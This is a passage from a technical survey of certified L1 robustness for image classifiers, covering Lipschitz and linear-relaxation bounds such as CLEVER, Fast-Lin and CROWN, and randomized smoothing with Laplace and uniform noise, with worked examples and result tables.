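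RAMP's joint accuracy was 1.7 points higher than E-AT's on two of the CIFAR-10 networks and 4.8 points higher on Carmon and colleagues' network. The larger gain may be unreliable, because RAMP's L∞ and L2 figures for that network are identical to those for another WideResNet-28-10 in the same comparison, which could be a coincidence or a copying error. On ImageNet, accuracy under L1 limited joint accuracy. RAMP raised accuracy under L1 but lowered it somewhat on unaltered images and under L∞.

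Extra training data may help more than a larger network. After RAMP, the two networks trained with extra data scored within a point of each other, although one has 70 layers and the other 28. The ResNet-50, trained without extra data, scored about ten points lower, but it also differs in architecture.

Training on only L1 and L∞ attacks works only when the L1 and L∞ balls largely account for the L2 threat. When Jiang and Singh raised the L2 budget from 0.5 to 1.5 and trained a ResNet-18 from scratch, E-AT's L2 accuracy fell to 25.5%, and its joint accuracy fell too. MAX, which also trains on L2 attacks, reached a joint accuracy of 35.6%. RAMP reached 37.1% by training on L2 and L∞ attacks instead of L1 and L∞. RAMP chooses its pair of attacks by comparing the volumes of the three balls, so the choice depends on the budgets.

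## L1 lower bounds computed from the network itself

One way to certify an image is to use the network's weights to work out how far the image's margin can fall within a given L1 distance. These certificates apply to the original network, whereas the noise-based ones in the next section apply to a smoothed version of it.

The bounds are valid but often loose. In 2018, the best L1 radii of this kind for networks with three to seven layers were 6 to 20 times smaller than the distances that the elastic-net attack found.

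### Dividing the margin by the steepest gradient

For a linear classifier, the L1 distance to the boundary is the margin divided by the largest absolute weight. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) extends this to any classifier with smooth outputs by using gradients instead of weights.

Take one wrong class, and let m be the correct class's logit minus that class's logit. Suppose an attacker moves in a straight line from x to x + δ. By Hölder's inequality, each small step lowers m by at most the step's L1 length times the largest absolute gradient entry at that point. Over the whole line, m therefore falls by at most ‖δ‖₁ times the largest such entry along the way. The wrong class can't win within an L1 distance of

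min{ m(x) / G(R), R },

where G(R) is the largest absolute entry of m's gradient anywhere within L1 distance R of x. G(R) is a local Lipschitz constant, the most that m can change per unit of L1 distance inside that ball. The certified radius of the image is the smallest of these values over all the wrong classes.

The certified radius can't exceed R because G(R) covers only the ball of that radius. A larger R raises this limit but may also bring in steeper gradients. Suppose m(x) = 2 and G(R) = 1 + R. With R = 0.5, the certified radius is 0.5, and with R = 2 it is 2/3. The best choice is R = 1, where R and m(x)/G(R) both equal 1.

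G(R) is hard to compute because it is a maximum over a ball. Hein and Andriushchenko derived upper bounds on the L2 version for kernel classifiers and networks with one hidden layer. They left other norms to future work and noted that the computation grows rapidly with more layers.

A global Lipschitz constant is much easier to bound than a local one, because you can just multiply one norm per layer. But the product has to allow for every layer amplifying the perturbation as much as it can, and for steep regions far from the image. In Hein and Andriushchenko's L2 tests, local constants gave guarantees up to eight times larger than global ones, even with only one hidden layer.

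### Estimating the steepest gradient with CLEVER

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, estimate the local Lipschitz constant by sampling. For L1, their CLEVER score works as follows:

1. Draw 1,024 random points from the ball of radius R and compute the gradient of m at each one.
2. Record the largest absolute gradient entry in the batch.
3. Repeat this for 500 batches.
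4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the 500 maxima and use its upper endpoint as the estimate of G(R).
5. Divide m(x) by this estimate, and cap the result at R.

The choice of distribution comes from extreme-value theory. If the rescaled maximum of many independent samples approaches a limiting distribution, that distribution must belong to one of three families. G(R) must have a finite upper endpoint, and only the reverse Weibull family has one. The fit was acceptable for nearly all images in a standard statistical test.

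However, a good fit doesn't show that the endpoint is correct. If a small region of the ball has very steep gradients and no sample lands there, the 500 maxima don't include those gradients, so the estimate of G(R) is too low and the score is too high.

A true lower bound can't exceed the distance of a successful attack, but in the published results for Inception-v3, the L2 score exceeded the Carlini–Wagner attack's distance on 15% to 25% of images, depending on the target class. On two other ImageNet networks, it did so on at most 4% of images. On an MNIST network with capped activations, the average score for random target classes was 2.57, higher than the average attack distance of 1.92.

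Sampling works especially poorly for L1. A point drawn uniformly from an L1 ball of radius 12 on CIFAR-10 differs from the original by about one grey level per value on average, and the largest change is typically about nine. The samples almost never include an image with a dozen values switched between black and white, although the radius allows it. If the margin is steepest near such images, CLEVER is likely to miss the steepest slope.

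### Goodfellow's objection and the reply

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, gives a simple counterexample in which each pixel is rounded to one of 256 levels before the image enters an undefended network. The rounding barely affects the network's predictions, but it makes the output constant between levels, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. All the gradients CLEVER samples are therefore zero, and it scores a fragile network as highly robust.

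The rounded network isn't Lipschitz continuous, so CLEVER's theory doesn't cover it. Goodfellow therefore replaces each jump with a short, steep ramp, which makes the function Lipschitz continuous. The ramps can be made short enough that the chance of sampling one is arbitrarily small. He adds that rounding errors on a computer can hide gradients in a similar way, for example when a sigmoid unit saturates. CLEVER gives no warning when gradients are hidden, so a user can't tell whether the network is robust or the estimate has failed.

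In their reply, *On Extensions of CLEVER*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) describe the score as a white-box tool for network designers, who know about any rounding step. Such a step leaves the image almost unchanged, so the designer can keep it when computing the output but ignore it when computing the gradient. They tested this on a 121-layer ImageNet network with two added input steps, a reduction to eight levels per colour and JPEG compression. Neither step made the network look more robust. For random target classes, the average L2 score was 0.36 without these steps, 0.26 with reduced colours and 0.28 with compression.

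This solves the problem only when the designer knows about the masking and can remove it. Networks can also learn to mask gradients during training, as the L∞-trained MNIST networks did with their brightness threshold of about 0.3. In a random sample from an L1 ball of radius 10 on MNIST, the largest change to any pixel is typically about 0.09, so the samples would rarely cross the threshold, even though an L1 attack can cross it easily.

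Even without masking, CLEVER provides no proof, because a finite sample can't rule out a steeper gradient elsewhere. Newer methods that estimate Lipschitz constants have the same limitation. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses L2 estimates to detect and reject adversarial images. Because an estimate can be too low and invalidate the guarantee without warning, the paper reports the certified cases separately. On a standard CIFAR-10 network, its detectors rejected every attack tested within the budget, but only 62% to 82% of these rejections had a formal guarantee.

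### Replacing each ReLU with two lines

Most image classifiers use the activation function ReLU(y) = max(y, 0), which is easy to bound with straight lines. Fast-Lin, a method that Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, introduced, uses such lines to find a linear function that is never larger than the margin anywhere in the ball. For an L1 budget ε, it works as follows:

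1. Find the range of each first-layer neuron's input. For a neuron with weights w, the input stays within ε · max |wᵢ| of its value at the original image.
2. If the range is entirely positive, the ReLU leaves its input unchanged. If it is entirely negative, the output is zero.
3. If the range runs from l < 0 to u > 0, enclose the ReLU between two lines. The upper line is u(y − l)/(u − l), and the lower line is a · y for some a between 0 and 1.
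4. Use these lines to bound the inputs of the next layer, and continue layer by layer up to the margin.

To bound the margin from below, Fast-Lin works backwards through the network. It replaces each uncertain ReLU with its lower line if the ReLU contributes positively to the margin, and with its upper line if it contributes negatively. Every layer is then linear, and they combine into a single function Ax + b. Over the L1 ball, this function is never less than

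Ax₀ + b − ε · max |Aᵢ|,

where x₀ is the original image. If this number is positive for every wrong class, the image is safe at budget ε. The lines depend on ε, so dividing the margin by max |Aᵢ| doesn't give the certified radius directly. Fast-Lin uses a binary search to find the largest ε that it can certify.

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, which improves the choice of lower line. Fast-Lin sets the slope a to u/(u − l), which makes the lower line parallel to the upper one. CROWN sets a to 1 if u ≥ |l| and to 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the ReLU and its lower line. For a range from −1 to 3, Fast-Lin's slope of 0.75 leaves an area of 1.5, while CROWN's slope of 1 leaves 0.5. CROWN also handles tanh, sigmoid and arctan activations, bounding them with tangents and chords.

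Wong and Kolter derived almost the same procedure from linear programming duality. Once the lines have replaced the ReLUs, finding the smallest possible margin is a linear programme, and any valid solution of its dual problem gives a lower bound on that margin. Wong and Kolter choose a dual solution that can be computed in one backward pass through the network. Weng and colleagues show that, for one particular choice of dual solution, the layer-by-layer bounds are identical to Fast-Lin's. Wong and Kolter used their bound mainly for training, by adjusting the weights to increase it.

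Fast-Lip, the other method from the Fast-Lin paper, computes a guaranteed upper bound on G(R) for the Lipschitz formula. It uses the neuron ranges to determine which ReLUs might switch on or off, then finds the largest value each gradient entry could take.

### A worked example

Consider a network with two pixels and the margin

m = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

At the image (0.5, 0.5), the first ReLU outputs 0.5 and the other two output 0, so the margin is 0.5. Lowering the first pixel by 0.25 reduces the first ReLU's output to 0.25 and raises the third's to 0.25, which brings the margin to zero. No smaller L1 change can do this, so the minimum adversarial distortion is 0.25.

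Interval bounds, the simplest method, keep only the range of each neuron. Within an L1 distance ε, the first ReLU outputs at least 0.5 − ε and the other two at most ε each. The margin is therefore at least 0.5 − 3ε, which certifies a radius of 1/6. This bound is loose because x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ can't both be positive.

Linear relaxation keeps track of how the two neurons depend on the pixels. Both inputs range from −ε to ε, so the upper line for each ReLU is (y + ε)/2. Adding the two lines gives

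(x₁ − x₂ + ε)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + ε)/2 = ε.

The pixel terms cancel, and the two ReLUs together subtract at most ε instead of 2ε. The first ReLU stays active for any ε up to 0.5, so the linear lower bound is x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 − ε. Its largest coefficient is 1, so it can fall by at most ε over the ball, from 0.5 − ε to 0.5 − 2ε. This certifies a radius of 1/4, which is the exact answer. Fast-Lin and CROWN give the same bound here because the example uses only upper lines.

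| Method | Bound on the margin or its gradient | Certified L1 radius |
|---|---|---|
| Product of layer norms | gradient entries at most 3 | 1/6 |
| Interval bounds | margin at least 0.5 − 3ε | 1/6 |
| Fast-Lip | gradient entries at most 2 | 1/4 |
| Fast-Lin and CROWN | margin at least 0.5 − 2ε | 1/4 |

### Certified radii beside attack distances

The next table compares average L1 results for random target classes, using 100 test images per network. All the networks are fully connected. The MNIST and seven-layer CIFAR-10 networks have 1,024 neurons per layer, and the other two have 2,048. Weng and colleagues computed all the figures except CROWN's, which Zhang and colleagues computed on the same networks. CLEVER's scores are estimates, and the elastic-net distances are upper bounds.

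| Network | Layer norms | Fast-Lip | Fast-Lin | CROWN | CLEVER | Elastic-net attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers | 0.360 | 5.10 | 3.88 | – | 7.42 | 17.26 |
| MNIST, 3 layers | 0.011 | 2.26 | 2.60 | 3.00 | 7.22 | 17.80 |
| MNIST, 4 layers | 0.002 | 0.73 | 1.58 | 1.88 | 8.98 | 17.20 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers | 0.000 | 0.32 | 1.19 | – | 9.71 | 21.64 |
| CIFAR-10, 6 layers | 0.000 | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 8.25 | 17.16 |
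| CIFAR-10, 7 layers | 0.000 | 0.09 | 0.86 | 1.09 | 8.63 | 22.18 |

Multiplying layer norms gives almost no guarantee beyond two layers. Linear relaxation does much better, but it also weakens with depth. The attack distance is 3.4 times the best certified radius on the two-layer network and 20 times on the seven-layer one. Errors build up because loose ranges in one layer leave more ReLUs uncertain in the next, which loosens the ranges after that.

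Under L1, Fast-Lip has the largest certified radius on the two-layer network, although it is worse than Fast-Lin there under L2 and L∞. This is probably because the dual norm for L1 depends only on the largest gradient entry, so Fast-Lip can bound each entry separately without loosening the bound at that step. For L2 and L∞, it has to combine the maximum values of all the entries, even if no single image attains them together. In deeper networks, many ReLUs in the last layers are uncertain, and Fast-Lip's bounds become too loose under every norm.

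A stronger attack would narrow the gap between the certified radius and the attack distance, but probably not by much. On a three-layer MNIST network with only 20 neurons per layer, Weng and colleagues could compute the exact minimum L∞ distance, which averaged 0.068. The attack's average distance was 0.081, 19% too high, while Fast-Lin certified a radius of 0.023, about a third of the true value. They didn't compute exact L1 distances, but the L1 gap on the same network was proportionally similar, with a certified radius of 2.86 and an attack distance of 10.72.

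Solving the linear programme exactly doesn't close the gap either. On that small network, it increased the certified L1 radius from 2.86 to 3.57 but took 82 seconds per image instead of 6 milliseconds. Most of the remaining looseness must then come from replacing the ReLUs with lines. On the larger networks, Fast-Lin took between 0.1 seconds and about a minute per image. CROWN took less than twice as long, and its certified L1 radii were 19% larger on the four-layer MNIST network and 26% larger on the seven-layer CIFAR-10 network.

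### Exact solvers and their limits

An exact solver considers both possible states of each uncertain ReLU. Once every ReLU is fixed as on or off, the network is linear, and a linear programme can check for adversarial examples. Reluplex, a 2017 solver, splits ReLUs into these two cases only when necessary. Mixed-integer solvers give each uncertain ReLU a variable that must be 0 or 1. In the worst case, a solver must check 2ᵏ combinations of states for k uncertain ReLUs.

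These solvers can handle an L1 ball because linear constraints can describe it. Each pixel gets a variable tᵢ with −tᵢ ≤ δᵢ ≤ tᵢ, and the sum of all tᵢ must be at most ε. But Reluplex was designed for L∞ and needs an extension for L1. Even under L∞, it took 5 to 13 hours per image on the three-layer network with 20 neurons per layer.

Weng and colleagues also proved that the minimum L1 adversarial distortion is hard to approximate. Their proof uses the set-cover problem, which involves finding the smallest number of sets that together contain every item on a list. In the simplest version of the proof, each pixel represents a set and each hidden neuron represents an item. Changing a pixel from 0 to 1 selects its set, and a neuron switches on when at least one selected set contains its item. The network's decision changes only when every neuron is on. Each selected set adds 1 to the L1 distance,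 so the minimum adversarial distortion equals the size of the smallest cover.

No polynomial-time algorithm can approximate set cover with n items to within a factor of about ln n unless P = NP, so the same holds for the L1 distance in a network with n neurons. With 10,000 neurons, ln n is about 9. The theorem concerns the worst case as networks grow, so a fast method can still be accurate on a particular network.

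### One certificate for every Lp distance

Training can increase certified radii far more than switching from Fast-Lin to CROWN does. On a three-layer MNIST network, adversarial training against L∞ attacks increased Fast-Lin's average L∞ radius from 0.022 to 0.173. But a network trained for guarantees under one norm may have almost no guarantees under another.

Croce and Hein combine L1 and L∞ guarantees in *Provable robustness against all adversarial $l_p$-perturbations for $p\geq 1$*. A ReLU network is linear inside each of many small, flat-sided regions. If an L1 ball and an L∞ ball around an image both stay inside its region and on the correct side of the decision boundary, so does their convex hull, just as for a linear classifier. Certificates that reach beyond the linear region, such as Fast-Lin's, guarantee robustness only in the union of the two balls.

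The size of the hull gives a radius for every other Lp distance. Let ε₁ and ε∞ be the two radii, let k be the whole part of ε₁/ε∞, and let α be the remaining fraction. If ε₁ lies between ε∞ and d · ε∞, the largest Lp ball inside the hull has radius

ε₁ / (k + α^q)^(1/q), with 1/p + 1/q = 1.

This gives ε₁ for p = 1 and ε∞ for p = ∞. With ε₁ = 2 and ε∞ = 2/255, the ratio ε₁/ε∞ is 255, so the L2 radius is 2/√255 ≈ 0.125. On CIFAR-10, the union of the L1 and L∞ balls guarantees an L2 radius of only 0.037.

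Before training, the linear regions are usually too small for this method to be useful. The example network is an extreme case, because two ReLUs are exactly at their switching point at (0.5, 0.5). The image therefore lies on the edge of its region, and the method certifies nothing, although the true L1 radius is 1/4.

Croce and Hein's training method, MMR-Universal, enlarges the regions. For each training image, it measures the L1 and L∞ distances to the nearest sides of the region and to the decision boundaries. Each distance r below a target γ adds a penalty proportional to 1 − r/γ to the training loss. The method doesn't train on L2 or any other norm, because the formula covers them.

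These were the first networks with provable guarantees for every p ≥ 1 at once. Croce and Hein tested them on CIFAR-10 with budgets of 2 for L1, 0.1 for L2 and 2/255 for L∞. About a third of the test images had certificates for all three, but the network classified only about half of the unaltered images correctly. Attack studies now commonly use an L1 budget of 12, six times as large as the one tested here.

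### Current verifiers and L1

Later versions of CROWN tighten its bounds. α-CROWN adjusts the slope of each lower line by gradient steps instead of fixing it at 0 or 1. β-CROWN also splits uncertain ReLUs into on and off cases, and with enough splits it can determine exactly whether an adversarial example exists within a given radius. The open-source library auto_LiRPA, which implements CROWN and α-CROWN, accepts L1, L2 and L∞ balls. Supporting L1 takes little extra work, because only the ε · max |Aᵢ| term depends on the norm. Most verification benchmarks, however, give each input value its own range, which corresponds to an L∞ threat model.

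In their tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) write that complete verification is impractical for real-time use on networks of interesting size, and that relaxed methods require less computation but are still too slow. They recommend building networks with a known Lipschitz constant, which need only one forward pass per certificate.

The certificate works for any Lp distance. For L1, suppose the absolute differences between two images' logits always sum to at most L times the L1 distance between the images. The certified radius is then the gap between the two highest logits, divided by L. For a single linear layer, L is the largest column sum of absolute weights, and the product of these sums across layers is an upper bound on L for the whole network.

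Most such networks control the L2 constant instead, by limiting each weight matrix's largest singular value. Their L2 certificates also hold for L1, but only at the same radius. Constraining the weights can reduce accuracy on unaltered images. Zhang and colleagues report that a global constant computed for a standard pretrained network gives bounds too loose to be useful.

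## L1 lower bounds from Laplace and uniform noise

Bounds computed from a network's weights loosen as the network gets deeper. Randomized smoothing avoids this by using only the network's outputs. It classifies many copies of an image, each with random noise added, and returns the most common class. A small change to the image hardly changes which noisy copies are likely, so for any network it can only slightly change how often each class is predicted.

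The certificate applies only to this smoothed classifier and has a small chance of being wrong. In 2020, the best results certified about a third of CIFAR-10 images at an L1 radius of 4, well below the budget of 12 that attack studies use.

### From votes to a radius

Let p be the probability that the network correctly classifies a noisy copy of the image. If p is above ½, the correct class wins the vote regardless of how the remaining probability is split among the other classes. A certificate therefore needs to bound how far p can fall when an attacker changes the image.

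For a deep network, no formula gives p, so the method estimates it. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, used the following procedure:

1. Classify 64 noisy copies and pick the most common class.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for that class.
3. Compute a lower bound on p that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high.
4. If the bound is above ½, convert it into a radius with a formula that depends on the noise. Otherwise, abstain.

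If 90,000 of the copies get the chosen class, the lower bound is about 0.897. If all 100,000 do, it is 0.99993 rather than 1, because a p slightly below 1 could also produce a unanimous vote. The second step uses new copies because reusing the votes that selected the class would bias the estimate upwards.

This procedure treats all the other classes as a single class with probability 1 − p, so it needs only one statistical bound. However, *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness* (2021) points out that it certifies nothing when p is ½ or less. An image whose correct class gets 45% of the votes is not certified, even if the runner-up gets only 10%.

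### Laplace noise

Laplace noise adds an independent random value zᵢ to each pixel value, with density proportional to e^(−|zᵢ|/b) and standard deviation √2 · b. The density of the whole noise vector z is proportional to e^(−‖z‖₁/b), so moving the image by an L1 distance r changes the probability of any set of noisy copies by a factor of at most e^(r/b).

Differential privacy requires a limit of this kind. It was designed to hide whether any one person's record is in a dataset by limiting how much the record can change the probability of any output. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (2018) applies the idea to images. Its method, PixelDP, can also add the noise inside the network, where the noise is scaled to how much the earlier layers can amplify a change to the image.

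After an L1 change of r, the probability of the correct class is at least e^(−r/b) · p, and the other classes together have at most e^(r/b) · (1 − p). The correct class stays ahead if the first number is larger, which gives a certified radius of

R = (b/2) · ln( p / (1 − p) ).

This is too cautious, because the two probabilities must add up to 1 and can't usually both reach their worst values. It is enough to keep the other classes below ½. Setting e^(r/b) · (1 − p) equal to ½ gives

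R = −b · ln( 2(1 − p) ).

Teng, Lee and Yuan derive this larger radius with a statistical test that compares the noise before and after the change. For b = 1 and p = 0.9, the radius increases from 1.10 to 1.61. *Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) obtains the same formula by minimising the vote over all possible classifiers.

The formula is tight, meaning that no larger radius holds for every network with the same p. For example, a network could look at one pixel and give the wrong class whenever that pixel is more than t above its original value. Noise alone causes this with probability ½ · e^(−t/b). If that probability equals 1 − p, then t is the certified radius, and an attacker who raises the pixel by t brings the vote to a tie.

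### Uniform noise

Uniform noise adds an independent value between −λ and λ to each pixel value, with every value equally likely. The noisy copies fill a cube with sides of length 2λ centred on the image. The privacy argument fails here because changing the image shifts the cube to include points that were impossible before, and no finite factor bounds how much more likely those points became. *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) instead measures how much the original and shifted cubes overlap.

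Noisy copies in the overlap are equally likely before and after the shift. In the worst case, the network is right everywhere in the part of the cube that the shift leaves behind and wrong everywhere in the part it adds. The probability p then falls by the share of the cube left behind, which is

1 − (1 − |δ₁|/2λ) · (1 − |δ₂|/2λ) · … · (1 − |δ_d|/2λ).

For a given L1 distance, this share is largest when the whole change is in one pixel value. With λ = 1, moving one value by 0.4 leaves 20% of the cube behind, while moving two values by 0.2 each leaves 19%. An L1 change of r can therefore lower p by at most r/2λ. The vote stays above ½ within a radius of

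R = 2λ(p − ½).

With λ = 1 and p = 0.9, the certified radius is 0.8. The radius can never exceed λ, even if the network classifies every noisy copy correctly. Lee and colleagues called the radius inadequate for this reason and used the derivation mainly as an introduction to their work on L0. A year later, uniform noise gave the best L1 results.

### The radii at equal noise

Yang and colleagues give one formula for the tight L1 radius that covers Laplace, uniform and Gaussian noise. It applies to any noise that is independent across pixels and has a symmetric density with a concave logarithm. The radius is the value that the noise on a single pixel stays below with probability p, and the worst classifier always depends on just one pixel.

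For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, this value is σ · Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter had proved the same radius for L2 in 2019. Converting this L2 certificate to L1 loses nothing, because no larger L1 radius can be certified from p alone, although L2 certificates often become weak when converted to L1.

The table gives the radii for noise with a standard deviation of 1, which means b = 0.71 for Laplace noise and λ = 1.73 for uniform noise.

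| p | Laplace, privacy argument | Laplace, tight | Gaussian | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.78 | 1.14 | 1.28 | 1.39 |
| 0.95 | 1.04 | 1.63 | 1.64 | 1.56 |
| 0.99 | 1.62 | 2.77 | 2.33 | 1.70 |
| 0.999 | 2.44 | 4.39 | 3.09 | 1.73 |

Uniform noise gives the largest radius until p reaches about 0.93. Above that, its radius barely grows because it is close to its maximum of 1.73, while the Laplace radius rises without limit.

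Certified radii above 1 are also smaller than they need to be. The worst case used to derive a radius of 1.39 changes one pixel value by 1.39, but pixel values in a valid image can't change by more than 1. *Improving L1-Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing by Leveraging Box Constraints* obtains larger radii by accounting for this limit.

### Why a cube suits L1

Yang and colleagues showed that, among noise distributions spread evenly over shapes of equal volume, cube-shaped noise is the best choice for small L1 shifts. When a shape shifts slightly, the part of the original that the shifted copy no longer covers is a thin slice. Its volume equals the length of the shift times the area of the shape's shadow in that direction. The worst L1 shifts run along a single pixel axis, so the best shape is the one whose largest shadow along any axis is smallest.

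In two dimensions, a square with an area of 1 has a projection of length 1 onto each axis. For a disc of the same area the length is 1.13, and for a diamond it is 1.41. A classifier smoothed with uniform noise from the diamond therefore loses votes 41% faster than one smoothed with noise from the square, even though the diamond is the L1 ball. In higher dimensions, the best shape for an L1 guarantee is a cube.

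The argument extends to non-uniform noise, whose level sets are the regions where its density exceeds a given value. Among densities with level sets of the same volumes, those with cube-shaped ones lose votes most slowly when p is ½. The result therefore concerns images that the smoothed classifier only just gets right, and Yang and colleagues note that it doesn't cover values of p far from ½. At equal standard deviation, the uniform radius grows about 2.4 times as fast as the Laplace radius just above p = ½, but the Laplace radius is larger at p = 0.99.

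Like uniform noise, noise with density proportional to e^(−‖z‖∞/λ) has cube-shaped level sets, but its certified radius has no upper limit. On CIFAR-10 this makes almost no difference. At equal standard deviation, its radius nearly matches that of uniform noise until p exceeds 0.9998, then grows very slowly. In the experiments, other cube-shaped noise distributions matched uniform noise but did not beat it.

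Zhang and colleagues propose dividing the Laplace density by a power of ‖z‖₁ instead, to bring noisy copies closer to the original image. In high dimensions, Laplace noise almost always has nearly the same L1 length, so the copies are rarely close to the original without this change. On CIFAR-10, for example, the average absolute change per value is within 6% of b in at least 90% of draws. Zhang and colleagues report better certified accuracy with the new density. Yang and colleagues tried similar changes to cube-shaped and spherical noise and found that, at equal variance, the changes only shrank the radii.

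### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10

Smoothing works well only if the network can classify noisy images, so researchers normally add the same kind of noise to the training images. The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent, at four L1 radii. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) is the source of the first three rows, and the last row comes from Yang and colleagues.

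| Noise and certificate | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace, privacy argument | 55.7 | 33.2 | 17.0 | 6.4 |
| Laplace, tight | 60.4 | 38.8 | 16.3 | 7.1 |
| Uniform | 69.8 | 59.4 | 43.7 | 29.2 |
| Uniform, stability training | 70 | 60 | 47 | 39 |

At a radius of 3, uniform noise certifies about four times as many images as Laplace noise. Yang and colleagues themselves report similar figures for the second and third rows, 7% and 27% at that radius. They chose the best noise level separately for each radius, so no single classifier achieves a whole row of their results.

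At a radius of 2, the result from the privacy argument is 0.7 points better than the result from the tight formula. For the same network and the same votes, the tight formula never gives a smaller radius, so the difference must come from training, the choice of noise level or sampling.

Stability training, which penalizes the network when its predictions for an image and its noisy copy differ, helps most at large radii. Pre-training on a reduced version of ImageNet raised certified accuracy slightly further, to 40% at a radius of 3 and 33% at 4.

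At an L1 radius of 2, uniform smoothing certifies over 40% of images, compared with about a third for MMR-Universal. But MMR-Universal's figure also includes L2 and L∞ guarantees, and its certificates are not subject to sampling error.

Reaching an L1 radius of 12 with uniform noise would require λ to be more than 12. The noise could then move each pixel value by more than 12 times the range from black to white, leaving little of the image for the network to recognise.

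### Why networks learn better with uniform noise

The radius formulas explain only part of the advantage of uniform noise. Certifying a radius of 3 with a standard deviation of 2.17 requires a p of 0.90 for uniform noise and 0.93 for Laplace noise. That difference seems too small to explain a fourfold gap in certified accuracy.

Yang and colleagues found that much more of the improvement came from how well networks learned to classify the noisy images. At equal noise levels, a fully connected network was equally accurate with Gaussian, Laplace and uniform noise, and uniform noise had a smaller advantage in certified accuracy for this network. AlexNet was considerably more accurate with uniform noise, and the gap was larger still for a Wide ResNet, the modern convolutional network used for their main results.

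Yang and colleagues then tested whether the advantage depends on the pixel grid. Rotating the images in the 3,072-dimensional pixel space before adding noise reduced the difference in training accuracy but did not remove it. Rotating the noise instead did remove it. They conclude that uniform noise works especially well with convolutional networks and natural images.

The second result is less informative than it looks, because similar accuracy is expected after a rotation that mixes many pixel values. Such a rotation turns the noise on each pixel into a sum of many small independent terms, which is close to Gaussian whatever the original noise was, so the three kinds of noise become nearly the same for any one pixel. The experiment suggests that the distribution of noise on individual pixels matters, but it doesn't explain why networks handle uniform noise better.

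### The limit in high dimensions

Larger images have more pixel values for an attacker to change, which raises the question of whether certified radii must shrink as images grow. Yang and colleagues prove a limit for any smoothing method that uses only the vote probability. Their theorem concerns methods that meet two conditions:

- If a class wins the vote at some image by a fixed amount, it still has at least half the votes at every image within a radius ε.
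- For any two images at least a distance of 1 apart, some classifier's vote probability differs between them by at least a fixed amount.

The second condition rules out noise so strong that every image gives the same result. For an Lk distance with k ≥ 1, the two conditions together imply that ε is at most a constant times the smaller of 1 and d^(1/k − 1/2).

For k above 2, this limit shrinks as images grow. Under L∞ it is proportional to 1/√d, which is about 1/55 for CIFAR-10 and 1/388 for ImageNet images of 224 × 224 pixels. Under L1 and L2 the limit stays constant, so the radius need not shrink as images grow, but it can't keep growing with them either.

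The experiments fit this result. With uniform noise and no stability training, Yang and colleagues certified 33% of ImageNet images and 27% of CIFAR-10 images at an L1 radius of 3, although the ImageNet images have 49 times as many values.

For L1, however, the constant limit depends on the unit of distance in the second condition. Two images at an L1 distance of 1 may differ only in one pixel value, from black to white, and a useful classifier doesn't need to tell them apart. If the classifier only has to separate images at least a distance D apart, rescaling the theorem multiplies the limit by D. L1 distances between different photographs usually grow with the number of pixels, so the theorem alone doesn't rule out larger L1 radii on larger images.

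Uniform noise is much weaker under other distances. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) proves upper bounds on the radii uniform noise can certify under any Lk distance. On CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 1 and p = 0.9, Lee and colleagues' formula gives uniform noise a certified L∞ radius of 0.15 grey levels, while Gaussian noise certifies 5.9. The uniform L1 radius is only 8% larger than the Gaussian one.

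### How Laplace-Bridged Smoothing avoids the votes

Lin and colleagues found that classifying 100,000 noisy copies of an image on a data-centre graphics processor took about 10 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 2 minutes for ImageNet. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a small, cheap computer, one CIFAR-10 image took more than 11 minutes even with a compact network.

Their method, Laplace-Bridged Smoothing, replaces the noisy copies with an approximation based on one run of the network. Its name comes from the Laplace bridge, a formula that converts between two families of probability distributions, and has nothing to do with Laplace noise. The method works as follows:

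1. Run the network on the original image, and compute how the inputs to its last layer would change with each pixel value.
2. Treat this relationship as linear, so that any noise on the pixels translates directly into noise on those inputs.
3. Add uncertainty about the last layer's weights, estimated from the curvature of the training loss, and approximate the logits with a Gaussian distribution.
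4. Use the Laplace bridge to convert the Gaussian into a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random lists of class probabilities that add up to 1.
5. Draw 100,000 such lists and count how often the predicted class has the highest probability.
6. Compute a lower bound on p from this count, and convert it into a radius with the usual formula.

Drawing from the Dirichlet distribution doesn't involve the network, so it is fast. The method took 0.7 seconds per CIFAR-10 image on the graphics processor and 1.4 seconds on the Raspberry Pi.

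The reported certified accuracy is also far higher than that of ordinary smoothing, although the networks were not trained on noisy images. With the Laplace radius formula, the accuracy is 84.3% at an L1 radius of 0.5 and 76.1% at a radius of 3. With the uniform formula, it is 86.1% and 81.0% at the same radii.

### Whether its bounds are valid

Lin and colleagues support the method with a theorem about the Laplace bridge. It bounds the difference between the class probabilities from the Gaussian logits and those from the Dirichlet distribution, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The divergence is at most a constant times the size of the logits' covariance matrix, plus smaller terms, so the bridge should be accurate when the logits vary little.

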